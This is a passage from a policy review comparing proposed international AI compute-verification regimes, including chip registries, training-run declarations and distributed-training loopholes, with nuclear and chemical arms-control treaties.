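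- **Speed.** The chemical inspection rules of 1997 still mostly work. AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months, so its inspectors would have to keep rewriting theirs.

The comparison with sarin makes the first gap look wider than it is. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to the precursor chemicals, equipment and factories, which do have legitimate uses and which the OPCW has been inspecting for decades. A network that only measures compute would also avoid some of the problem, since it would leave others to judge whether the computing is dangerous.

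The proposed body would be a new organisation modelled on the OPCW as an institution, especially in its dealings with industry, and on the CTBTO in its architecture. Its main layer would be a Global AI Monitoring Network, which would collect power-grid data, semiconductor export data, patterns in cloud use, and telemetry (automatic usage readings) that operators volunteer. The next layer would be on-site inspections, prompted by an anomaly in the data or a request from a member state. The most important facilities would also have routine visits.

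The last element of the Uppsala design differs from the test ban. Under the CTBT, a member state has to request an inspection, whereas in the Uppsala design a sufficiently odd reading would trigger one automatically. The stated reason is that states tend not to request a formal challenge inspection when a great power backs the suspected violator, so a system that waits for an accusation may never inspect. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) gives Syria as an example of such protection. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons while Russia shielded it with vetoes in the UN Security Council.

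The argument is plausible, but the post gives no cases to support it. It mentions an analysis of past challenge inspections but leaves the results for later work. Even if inspections were automatic, somebody would have to decide what counts as an anomaly, and governments could fight over that instead of over accusations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that no published study has measured how often power data would falsely indicate an AI training run, so nobody yet knows how often such a trigger would send inspectors to other facilities, such as climate-modelling centres. The post lists calibration as future work and doesn't explain whether a council could call off an automatic inspection. One option might be the OPCW's rule that a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. That would prevent a simple majority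 from blocking an inspection, but a country could still refuse to let inspectors in.

The Uppsala proposal clearly adopts two of the six features of the test-ban system, the continuous flow of data and the right of any member to request an inspection. It has no equivalent of the stations, since most of its data would come from power companies, customs offices and cloud providers, in whatever form they already keep it. Operators could also stop volunteering telemetry at any time. The test-ban system gives every member all the data, but the post has only a closing phrase about "multilateral information sharing", which could mean raw readings for everyone or an annual summary. The post also doesn't discuss whether the staff would judge violations, or whether the network could start before a treaty takes effect. Nothing obvious prevents an early start, because much of the data already exists.

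### The test ban as a warning

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, looks at how the test-ban negotiations went wrong. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell a buried explosion from an earthquake, but both numbers came from governments' judgements of how much doubt they could accept, not from seismologists. The treaty that the powers signed later that year was only a partial ban. It left out underground tests, the one kind that needed inspectors.

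Daley expects a fight over a compute threshold like the one over test-ban verification. Governments would have to agree how large a hidden training run the system must catch, how quickly, and with what probability, and no measurement can settle those questions. He recalls the argument over "decoupling", a real method in which a state muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed the geology and engineering most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as fatal, while supporters stressed how difficult the method was and what a state risked if caught. Similarly, someone will always be able to describe another way to hide a training run.

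This history also suggests that automatic triggers cannot bypass politics. Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences will be. He also wants experts trusted by all parties to test claims about evasion and publish their conclusions without revealing how to evade detection. These steps would make it harder to reopen the argument each time an agreement comes close, though they would not end it, and Daley doesn't claim they would.

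Daley also borrows the test ban's preparatory science. The Group of Scientific Experts tested monitoring methods for two decades before the CTBT adopted many of them, and Daley wants AI companies, chip makers, cloud providers and government agencies to start similar joint tests, in much shorter cycles. The first could be unofficial. This is close to the CTBT's practice of building its monitoring system before the treaty is in force, although test exercises fall well short of a working network.

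Daley's reference case relies on declarations and records rather than a monitoring network like the CTBTO's. The United States and China would have to declare any training run above a set size in advance. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly controlled secretariat would receive narrow extracts, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for access if something looked wrong. The CTBTO shares all its data with every member state, but Daley wants each report to reveal as little as possible beyond whether a party has complied. Few governments mind sharing the earthquake data that seismometers collect while monitoring for bomb tests, whereas an AI cluster's records might show a rival how fast a country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis.

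### What the other designs copy

The CTBT's monitoring system detects nuclear explosions, while most other arms-control bodies track stocks of materials and weapons, such as plutonium, chemicals and missiles. The usual plan for AI is to track chips, so designers understandably model their proposals on those other bodies.

Belfield's proposed agency follows the IAEA, and his export agreement follows the NPT. It is less clear whether MIRI's draft treaty follows the CTBT. Its organs have the same names as the CTBT's, but so do those of the older chemical weapons treaty, so the names are weak evidence. For controls on research, *Article IX* of the If Anyone Builds It draft treaty points to a science centre that grew out of the American Nunn-Lugar programme, which secured and dismantled weapons in the former Soviet Union. It also suggests that states consider extending the concept of crimes against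 humanity.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, has gone through the IAEA's methods in the most detail. Critics often reject an "IAEA for AI" by comparing whole organisations. She breaks the agency's safeguards work into 24 tools, looks for a counterpart to each in the development of models and in compute, and rates it on technical difficulty, the need for cooperation between governments, political interest and time. The ratings are her own judgements. She works through three tools at length:

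- The Open Source Information System gathers news, company announcements, journal articles and social media posts about nuclear activity. It updates twice a day and tags each item by country and facility, and analysts correct the tags by hand. An AI version could cover model releases, patents and chip shipments. Krawec rates it highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission.
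- Under the Voluntary Reporting Scheme states tell the IAEA more than they must, or tell it more often, for example about exports of uranium ore concentrate. AI developers do something similar when they publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. She gives this medium feasibility, since it depends on the companies' goodwill.
- In a Physical Inventory Listing a nuclear site itemises all its nuclear material by type, quantity, location and form. A data centre could do the same for its chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment, and submit the list in confidence. Here the feasibility is low, because no international body has the power to demand it.

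Of the three tools Krawec considers, the easiest collects what people choose to publish, and only the hardest gives inspectors a list to check against the hardware in the racks. This is a problem for anyone who wants a treaty. She proposes comparing several streams of information, as the IAEA does with states' reports, its inspectors' measurements and what it learns elsewhere. She does not compare her proposal to the test ban, but her public database would be closer to the CTBTO's openness than to the IAEA's confidentiality, since anyone could read it.

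Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, discusses the test ban alongside the IAEA and the American-Russian treaties. He did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team. He finds that the strongest verification system in each of these three groups has had no known major failure. The test-ban network detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, and the main suspected violation of an earlier ban, a possible secret test in 1979, came before the network existed. This is a good record, but detecting North Korea's tests was not very demanding because North Korea announced them. Nobody knows how the network would have done against a state trying hard to muffle a test. Baker gives similar costs for the two international systems, about $100 million for test-ban verification in 2020 and $150 million for IAEA verification in 2022.

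Baker's proposal for AI largely leaves out the sensor stations. He would build a tamper-evident log, or a similar mechanism, into the chips and send inspectors to check that the chips are where their owners say and that the mechanisms are intact. He adapts this from the IAEA's system of nuclear accounting, in which states declare their nuclear material and inspectors visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how dangerous it is. The inspectors take quick measurements of many containers and precise ones of a random sample, which gives them a 90 to 95% chance of detecting any diversion of the most sensitive material.

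Baker keeps a lesson from the test ban about the order in which to build a monitoring system. States could add monitoring stations without waiting for the treaty, while on-site inspections stalled. The IAEA's inspectors also began with research reactors and only later covered all the declared nuclear facilities in a country. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for monitoring AI, with flexible powers that governments could expand when the political will appeared.

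Baker's account of the IAEA also shows a weakness in its model. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities without the agency noticing, while under its standard agreements, which covered declared sites. According to the experts Baker draws on, the negotiators had assumed that intelligence services would find undeclared sites, that few states could manage a secret programme, and that nobody would accept inspectors who could go anywhere. After the Iraqi programme came to light in 1991, the agency gained wider powers in the states that agreed to them, but Baker thinks it still needs tips from intelligence services.

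Al Ramiah and colleagues judge the IAEA's record more favourably, crediting it with uncovering Iran's secret enrichment in the early 2000s. According to Wasil and colleagues, an Iranian opposition group exposed the programme in 2002 and the inspectors confirmed it afterwards. The difference matters for AI because a body that copies the IAEA will be good at checking declared chips but will depend on others to find undeclared ones. The test-ban network is designed to detect events that no state has declared. This is the best argument for the Uppsala design, provided that large training runs produce a signal that a network can detect.

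Two proposals borrow from the OPCW. The Uppsala proposal favours the way it works with industry, while Al Ramiah and colleagues adapt its annual declarations of facilities and materials into a registry of chips and a duty to report data centres. Their paper discusses four precedents in detail, and the test ban is not among them. From the NPT they take a bargain in which states accept limits in return for access to the peaceful technology. Another of the four is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines, which they admire for its urgency. They also draw smaller parts from other sources. Their quotas for chip factories resemble the US government's quotas for controlled drugs and the OPEC countries' limits on oil.

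Al Ramiah and colleagues model their export controls on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of states that since 1996 has kept common lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. Wasil and colleagues point out that the group decides everything by consensus and has no procedure for expelling a member, so Russia has been able to block updates to the lists since it invaded Ukraine. This is a problem for chip rules, which need updating more often than most. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that voluntary measures will not be enough, and propose binding rules with quicker procedures.

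Designers borrow two practices from the fight against financial crime. The first is identity checks on customers, which cloud providers would carry out as banks do. The second is the Financial Action Task Force's country reviews, on which Trager and colleagues partly model their certification.

The five case studies by Wasil and colleagues cover the IAEA, the START treaties, the OPCW, Wassenaar and the Biological Weapons Convention. They conclude that verification is essential, and their clearest evidence is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff under that treaty until defectors revealed it. They also find that states join more readily when they get something in return, such as help with nuclear energy or peaceful chemistry. None of the five cases is like the CTBT, whose verification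 system operates even though the treaty has not taken effect.

Other proposals mostly refer to the test ban in passing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), which Akash Wasil also co-wrote, lists among its references a work on detecting nuclear tests with commercial satellites. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, is closer to the test ban's network of monitoring stations. Public computing clusters around the world would send measurements of their own workloads to an open observatory, so that researchers could learn to distinguish training from running finished models and from ordinary computing. The project could begin now with existing equipment. But because the cluster operators would be volunteers with nothing to hide, it would be more useful for calibrating instruments than for detecting violations.

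### The designs against the six features

The scores below are judgements based on published texts, some of them short. "Unclear" means that a design leaves a point open or treats it too briefly to score. No design in the table clearly adopts the rule that every member receives all the data.

| Design | Model it follows | Standard sensors on members' territory | Continuous data to one centre | All members get all data | Staff leave the verdict to states | Any member may request an inspection | Runs before a treaty is in force |
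|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Monitoring Network (Andersson Sundén and colleagues) | CTBTO for architecture, OPCW as institution | Partly: mostly existing data | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, plus automatic triggers | Unclear |
| US-China reference case (Daley) | Test-ban politics and joint testing | Partly: records kept by operators | Partly: reports during training | No | Unclear | Unclear: the secretariat asks for access | Partly: joint tests come first |
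| International AI Agency (Belfield) | IAEA and NPT | Partly: monitoring equipment in data centres | Unclear | Unclear | No: the agency finds countries compliant or not | Unclear | Partly: national institutes begin the work |
| International Superintelligence Agency (MIRI) | IAEA, among others | Partly: the agency monitors declared sites | Unclear | No, at least for reports on research | No: the agency can refuse a training run | Unclear: a Council majority approves | No: the treaty creates the agency |
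| Coalition agreement (Scher and colleagues) | American-Russian arms treaties | Partly: states monitor declared sites | Unclear | Unclear | No: inspectors approve runs on the spot | Unclear | No |
| Compute Pause Button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | IAEA, OPCW, Wassenaar | Partly: controls inside chips | Unclear | Partly: states share some export data | No: a chip can block a run by itself | Unclear | Partly: voluntary steps first |
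| International AI Organisation (Trager and colleagues) | Aviation and shipping agencies, Financial Action Task Force | No | No | Unclear | No: it certifies countries | Unclear | Unclear |

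## What would each body record about chips and data centres?

Inspectors need a list of chips to check against a data centre's racks, and five of the proposals describe how to compile one. OHGOOD, the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database, would track each AI chip from owner to owner. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are chips such as Nvidia's H100.) *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* (Behrens, Janků and colleagues, 2024) describes a Global Compute Registry, which the Centre for Future Generations' consortium would run with the backing of the G7 countries.

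The other three lists are parts of larger designs. Al Ramiah and colleagues include a supply registry and a chain of custody (a record of everyone who has held a chip) in their Compute Pause Button. Belfield would start his Secure Chips Agreement with a chip registry. Scher and colleagues at MIRI would have governments list their chips and gather them into declared data centres.

| Field | OHGOOD | Global Compute Registry | Pause Button | Secure Chips Agreement | MIRI agreement |
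|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip type | Yes | No, only total capacity | Yes, with technical specifications | Covers only the most advanced chips | Yes |
| Serial number | Yes | No | Yes, as a cryptographic identifier | Yes, as a refinement | Yes, where one exists |
| Owner | Yes, including who really controls a company | Yes | Yes, with past owners | Yes | Not among the fields |
| Location | Not at first | Yes | Yes | Through later location checks | Yes |
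| Transfers | About a week afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes | 14 days beforehand, with approval |
| Cluster size | No | Yes | Not in the chip record | Separately, in aggregate | Yes, with the links between chips |
| Cloud customers | Yes | Yes, with type of use | Cloud providers keep the records | Large jobs, in aggregate | Not among the fields |

The designs differ most in whether they list chips or clusters. Factories make millions of AI chips a year and the chips are easy to carry, so Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that a chip-level record has to be largely automated. A list of clusters is much shorter, but it would be little use to police who found fifty H100s in a warehouse. With a chip-level record, they could use the serial numbers to find the last recorded owner.

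The MIRI register is the only one with a field for the links between chips, but it has no field for the owner. Governments would submit the register, and each would be responsible for all the large clusters on its territory, regardless of who bought them.

### Who supplies the entries

In OHGOOD, the manufacturer sends the register an identifier and a description of each new chip. The buyer must confirm every later sale, so that a seller can't claim to have sold chips it kept. Cloud companies also report rentals, since the firm that trains a model often doesn't own the hardware. The register stops tracking a chip when it reaches a low-risk owner, such as a gamer with one graphics card, but keeps a reference such as the shop's order number in case the chip later turns up in an AI laboratory. OHGOOD sets no fixed threshold for low risk, but suggests considering the type of chip, the quantity,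 and signs of concealment such as unusual payment methods.

Belfield thinks a basic registry could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. This is simple, but it leaves out specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave, whose chips would appear only as sales by Nvidia. Al Ramiah and colleagues go further up the supply chain. They want the firms that equip chip factories to report on lithography machines and the fast memory that AI chips need, so that nobody can build a secret production line.

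Behrens and colleagues rely on the owners of large clusters to report each cluster's location, capacity, customers and changes of possession. The proposal gives no figure for "large" and no way to check the reports. As a precedent, it cites a Biden order, since revoked, that required American owners of large clusters to report their location and capacity.

Under the MIRI agreement, governments would have to submit their registers within 120 days of its entry into force and update them at least every 90 days. They would also have to ask the technical body for approval before moving AI chips, even within their own country.

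### How to check an entry

The simplest check is to compare records that different people keep. In the Pause Button scheme, inspectors would compare the registry with factories' output logs, customs and shipping papers, and the purchase records of the big cloud companies. A factory that hid part of its production would have to falsify its logs as well as its sales records, and a dealer who diverted a shipment would need false papers at both borders. Customs officers could seize chips that had no entry in the registry. Under Belfield's proposal, the last company in the chain of custody would be responsible if a chip disappeared, so every company would have a reason to find out who its buyers are.

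All of this assumes that each chip's serial number is genuine. An owner could put copied serial numbers on dummy chips, show those to the inspectors and use the real chips elsewhere. OHGOOD's solution is a secret key inside each chip, which lets the chip sign messages that no copy could sign. A separate component holding such a key costs less than a dollar, compared with more than $40,000 for a top AI chip. But a cheat could swap it, so the key has to be on the same piece of silicon as the processor, which means designing it into new chips.

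A key of this kind also makes it possible to check a chip's location from a distance. A computer sends the chip a puzzle that only the chip's key can solve, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near. Belfield gives the example of a chip that should be in Europe but is in China, and expects its reply to be a few microseconds late. The delay would be tens of milliseconds, because a signal in optical fibre takes about a millisecond to cover 200 kilometres, so the method is easier than he suggests. A slow reply proves less, since a congested network also causes delays.

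Scher and colleagues rely more on inspectors, who could watch every transfer in person. They suggest that a team should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction. Otherwise, an owner could report working chips as scrap and keep using them.

### Chips sold before the registry opened

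The procedures in OHGOOD and the Pause Button both begin when a chip is made, so they would not register the millions of AI chips already in use. Behrens and colleagues avoid this problem by placing the duty to report on whoever possesses a large cluster, however old its chips are.

Belfield points out that chips soon go out of date. This helps with export controls but much less with a fixed limit on FLOP, because an H100 from 2023 that still runs in 2030 will do as many operations per second as it did when new.

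Scher and colleagues therefore want to find the existing chips. They point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so it doesn't help much that new chips will soon outnumber them. Owners would have to report their clusters, and officials would compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip makers and server companies such as Dell and Supermicro. Governments could buy chips, or subsidise electricity for owners who house them in monitored buildings. They would also buy broken chips, so that nobody could repair them in secret.

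Most owners would keep their property. Sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would generally stay in place, with monitoring equipment added. Groups of chips totalling fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to larger facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The schedule starts with the largest clusters:

| Size of cluster in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target date for registration |
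|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except for the largest clusters, each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size, running from the first day, would reach the total the agreement forbids. The last row conflicts with the agreement itself, which gives governments 120 days to locate every cluster of more than 16 chips. Two years is probably the more realistic figure.

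Smuggled chips are harder to find because the sales records show the wrong owner. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably been smuggled into China. Because that range is so wide, a new registry could assume little about how many chips are missing from the records.

### What a chip count can show

A count of chips becomes useful when combined with their speed. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format, so 10¹⁵ is a fair round figure. Suppose that the chips reach half of this speed in practice and that a developer wants to do 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days:

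- One chip does 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.
- In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it does about 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP.
- The run therefore needs 10²⁶ ÷ (4.3 × 10²¹), or about 23,000 chips.

The number of chips depends on the assumptions. It is nearly 30,000 if they run at 40% of full speed, but only about 11,600 if the developer trains in an 8-bit format, in which an H100 is twice as fast. No registry has a field for running speed or training format, so inspectors would have to work with a range.

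A chip count is most useful for ruling out training runs. If a country's complete register shows 5,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on them would take about 15 months at half their peak speed. An inspector could therefore rule out a 100-day run of that size on those chips without visiting a site. The developer could still have rented chips abroad, so the register should also list cloud providers' customers.

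The count is much less useful for showing what the chips did, because the entry is the same whether they train models or run finished ones. Our 23,000 chips could pass MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in a day, so any large data centre could violate it in about a day. To learn which ones do, a monitoring body has to know what the chips are computing.

Small gaps in the count matter too, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days needs only about 230 chips, 1% of our 23,000. Belfield expects random audits to be enough to catch diversion, because a data centre for the largest runs needs so many chips. He is right about runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. If 5% of the chips were missing, an auditor who looked for 60 randomly chosen serial numbers would have a 95% chance of noticing. If only 1% were missing, the same audit would fail more than half the time, and the auditor would have to look for about 300 serial numbers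 to have a 95% chance. A lower compute threshold therefore requires more thorough audits.

### Sixteen chips that nobody watches

The 16 H100s that MIRI would leave unmonitored do 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at 16-bit precision and 50% use, so they would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which training is banned. Scher and colleagues say two years because they assume 8-bit training. Their counting rule takes the total number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't halve the counted compute by using lower-precision numbers.

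The limit of 16 H100s is a compromise. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individuals own that many, and nobody would exceed the limit by accident with a few old games consoles. A higher limit would let groups reach the banned level sooner, but a lower one would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues already expect trouble enforcing a limit of 16. They think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too, but finding sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Even so, they say the limit may have to fall to eight.

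This assumes that each group of 16 works alone. If several groups can train one model together, 15 would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, on hardware worth about $7.5 million. For 10²⁶ FLOP, a cheat would need about 1,450 groups, costing more than $700 million.

Until recently, slow connections made it impractical to train one model across several sites. After each small step of training, the chips have to combine their corrections to the model, and a full set of corrections is as large as the model. Over a 100-megabit internet connection, one copy of a model with 100 billion 16-bit numbers takes about four and a half hours to send. Newer methods reduce the traffic by letting each site train its own copy for many steps and merging the copies occasionally. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research from Google DeepMind that got comparable results with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. They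 concede that this undermines one of their proposals, which would limit how many chips can communicate at high speed.

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish training that a developer spreads over several clusters from decentralised training, which uses machines contributed by a community. In decentralised training, no single owner controls enough chips to stand out in a registry, and the run is harder to shut down. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, startups had already trained models across continents with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model), far fewer than the 175 billion in GPT-3 in 2020. Kryś and colleagues think it is unclear whether decentralised training can keep up with the largest models.

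How easily a state could evade a register by splitting its chips among smaller sites depends on where the regime sets its limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a state dividing 100,000 H100s among 20 data centres of 5,000 each. If the split made the run 30% more expensive, a government determined to cheat could easily pay. A register of only the largest clusters would miss all 20 sites, but under MIRI's rule each would have more than 300 times the limit.

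*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines the harder case, in which the evader keeps every site at 16 H100-equivalents. The sites communicate over consumer internet at 100 megabits a second, while the authorities watch internet traffic and power use and inspect suspicious buildings. This is a demanding test of both the evader and the rule, since no published limit on cluster size is stricter than 16 H100-equivalents.

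MIRI's draft agreement defines a cluster to include any chips that work on a task together over a network, wherever they are, so a distributed run above the limit would already be illegal. The definition also covers chips whose connections between machines exceed 25 gigabits a second in total, which is faster than home connections. A run at 100 megabits a second uses 1/250 of that, so only the clause about working together would apply, and inspectors can't apply it without knowing what the chips are doing. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concedes that a prohibition isn't necessarily enforceable. A violator could hide thousands of chips in small groups and deny wrongdoing if one group were found. The agreement would also ban research into training methods that work outside monitored facilities, though much of that research is already public.

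*The Closing Window* (2026) lists further responses, the most promising of which is to cap the memory of unmonitored clusters. Each site normally has to hold a whole copy of the model, so a cap would restrict the size of model that small sites could train. Several sites could split a copy, but they would then have to exchange much more data. Governments could also lower the limit on chips, which would mean tracking many more people's hardware. They could ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, which a competent cheat might disguise, or leave the search to intelligence agencies.

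A developer can also split a run without hiding any chips, by renting from several cloud companies and staying below the reporting threshold at each. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to bank customers who break up a large deposit to avoid money-laundering checks. The Global Compute Registry could detect this more easily, because every provider in its member states would report its customers to the registry, where their orders could be added up. Under the Pause Button scheme, each provider keeps its own records and reports only what it finds suspicious.

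The internet scholar Milton Mueller is the most sceptical. According to the same paper, he argues that AI compute is just distributed computing and that governing it would require control of all such infrastructure, which is unrealistic. He may be right about computing in general, but a training run spread over 1,450 sites would still need 23,000 chips, nearly all from the same few manufacturers, even though it would no longer need a large building.

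The objection therefore weakens a limit on cluster size more than a record of individual chips. Belfield's plan or the Pause Button would record each of the 240 chips in our 15 hidden groups, and OHGOOD would require a shell company to name the people who control it. Scher and colleagues considered registering every AI chip but decided against it, expecting few to remain unaccounted for once the clusters were registered. Under their plan, governments would only make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales of loose chips. If distributed training keeps improving, full registration seems better, though it would record many harmless owners. It would still miss chips smuggled before it began, and 240 is less than a quarter of one percent of even the lowest estimate for China.

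## What would each body record about a training run?

A monitoring body can use a register of chips to work out how much computing a country could do, but it needs information about individual jobs to find out whether any of that computing went into a forbidden or unsafe model. Under most designs, developers would therefore declare their large training runs. The designs differ on how large a run must be to require a declaration, how much of the run the developer must show, and how the declaration could be checked.

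### What a developer would declare

Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after releasing it. Belfield therefore ties scrutiny to planned FLOP, which a company knows beforehand. In the first phase of his proposed national regulation, a company would notify its government before a run of about 10²⁶ FLOP or more. Later the notice would expand into a risk assessment arguing that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants must do. The assessment would cover the abilities and risks the company expects, its information security and its plans for testing the model, and outside assessors might comment on it. Eventually the company might need approval for the run, as it would for a rocket launch or certain dangerous biological experiments.

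Belfield thinks this would be a small burden on companies, because they plan such runs at length anyway. In 2024 he expected only a few companies to be able to train at this scale, each once or twice a year. A regulator would then read perhaps a dozen files a year.

*Article IV* of MIRI's draft treaty sets the reporting threshold ten thousand times lower, at 10²² FLOP, and requires more information. Before the run starts, the developer's government would send the agency all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. Agency staff would get supervised access to all the training data, with a log of who looked at what and protection against copying. If they thought the access was insufficient, they could refuse the run. They would also approve in advance a set of small changes the developer could make during training, and the developer would report each change when making it. This is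 sensible, since engineers often have to adjust a run that becomes unstable.

The agency can extend its 30-day review as often as it likes, though a government that finds the delay excessive can appeal to the Director-General or the Executive Council. At half their peak speed, 1,000 H100s do 5 × 10²³ FLOP in less than 12 days, so the review could easily take longer than the training. That would be a heavy burden on developers who train a model, look at the result and train again. The agency would also have far more reports to read than Belfield's regulator, because 16 H100s can reach the reporting threshold in a week or two. The Council could relieve some of this with a two-thirds vote to exempt activities such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests. Exempt runs could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit under the agency's oversight.

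*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes declarations at regular intervals instead of a request before each run. The working paper, published by the research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 18 experts but has not yet been formally peer reviewed. Developers and cloud companies would declare which large clusters they own and what they used them for. The declarations of use would include the training code, the data, the finished model, intermediate results and figures on how hard the chips worked. This is more than MIRI asks for, but developers would submit it through technology designed to let inspectors learn whether a run complied and almost nothing else.

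| | *Article IV* | Belfield | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest run covered | 10²² FLOP | About 10²⁶ FLOP | Thousands of chips for several months |
| When | Before the run | Before the run | At regular intervals |
| FLOP | Estimate of the total | Implied by the threshold | Follows from the code and chip use |
| Place | Through the list of declared sites | Through separate reports on data centres | Yes, by cluster |
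| Start and end dates | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Purpose | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Training code | All of it | Not named | Yes, in protected form |
| Training data | Supervised access | Not named | Yes, in protected form |
| The model | Copies on request | Access for safety testers | Yes, in protected form |
| Safety plan | Not named | Yes | Only if a rule requires one |

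The gaps in the table would probably disappear once officials drew up a form. Inspectors who want to compare a run with a site's electricity use need to know when it started and ended. The exemptions in MIRI's treaty can't be applied unless the developer states the run's purpose. The safety plan is a real difference in approach. Belfield wants the company to make the case that the run is safe, while the treaty gives the agency the underlying information and lets it decide.

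More importantly, Baker and colleagues cover only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s at half speed for two months would do about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is five times MIRI's threshold for a ban and 500 times its threshold for reporting. Baker and colleagues give the most thorough account of how to check a declaration, but it therefore covers none of the runs that MIRI's treaty, the most detailed text, would allow without an exemption.

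### What happens while the model trains

Under *Article IV*, the agency could ask at any time for a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model partway through training. The developer would also have to provide the finished model on request. If monitoring showed worrying abilities or behaviour, the agency could order a pause of that run or a whole class of runs, including those at other laboratories, until it judged that they could safely continue. The text leaves the details of monitoring to an unwritten annex and doesn't define a worrying ability.

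Under *Article VII*, the agency would continuously verify how owners use all the chips at every declared site, with methods that its staff would choose and update. Possible methods include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and devices in or attached to the chips. Operators might also have to declare each job, and the agency could repeat some of the jobs at its own facility to check whether the declarations were accurate.

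MIRI's drafters don't assume that these methods will work. If the agency can't be sufficiently sure what a group of chips is doing, the owner has to switch them off, and inspectors or approved devices check that they stay off. This makes the treaty less dependent on technology than it looks, because the owner loses the use of the chips if the methods fall short. It also gives owners a strong reason to help develop better methods. But idle chips at a large data centre would cost billions of dollars, and it's hard to imagine a government accepting that on the judgement of an international secretariat.

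The agency could also restrict how the chips run, for example by limiting their speed, the number formats they may use or the data they can exchange. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a catalogue by Scher and Thiergart, illustrates the limit on data exchange with a group of 128 chips that have fast connections to one another but a very slow one to the rest of the data centre. They can still answer customers' questions, because text takes up little space, but they can't efficiently join a larger training run. An inspector would only have to check the wiring, without seeing any code. Training methods that need little data exchange between chips could get around this restriction.

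Belfield's version of continuous monitoring is lighter. Auditors of the largest data centres would receive detailed but anonymous usage reports, which they could check by sending a cryptographic puzzle to a random chip. A chip that is busy with something else will respond late, so the auditors learn that it is in use but not what for. This catches an owner who falsely claims that chips are idle. It doesn't help much in a busy cloud, where late responses are expected because most chips are working for customers.

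### From Shavit's scheme to six layers

Most later work on checking training runs originates in a 2023 proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, he adapted proof of learning, a technique by Jia and colleagues. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint and records which data it uses next. Anyone with those records can start from one checkpoint, repeat the training on the recorded data, and see whether it produces the next checkpoint. Because training involves many random choices, it is hard to invent a convincing series of checkpoints without doing the training.

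Shavit wanted the chips to keep the records. Their firmware, the basic software that controls them, would periodically save a copy of the model's numbers and compute a hash, a short string that changes completely if even one number does. The chip would store the hash or send it to a server that the inspectors trust. Inspectors would later collect the logs from a sample of chips and compare them with the developer's account of its training. Shavit suggested running these checks on a neutral cluster that both sides agree on, because the ideal method, mathematical proofs that check a computation without revealing it, takes far too much computing at this scale. He left the most difficult part, a protocol that is both efficient and provably secure, to future work.

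Baker and colleagues ask what else inspectors would have to establish. They started from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency and reduced the task to four claims:

1. The developer did the computing that it declared.
2. That computing complied with the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large job.
4. No undeclared data centre, or scattered collection of chips, could have done one.

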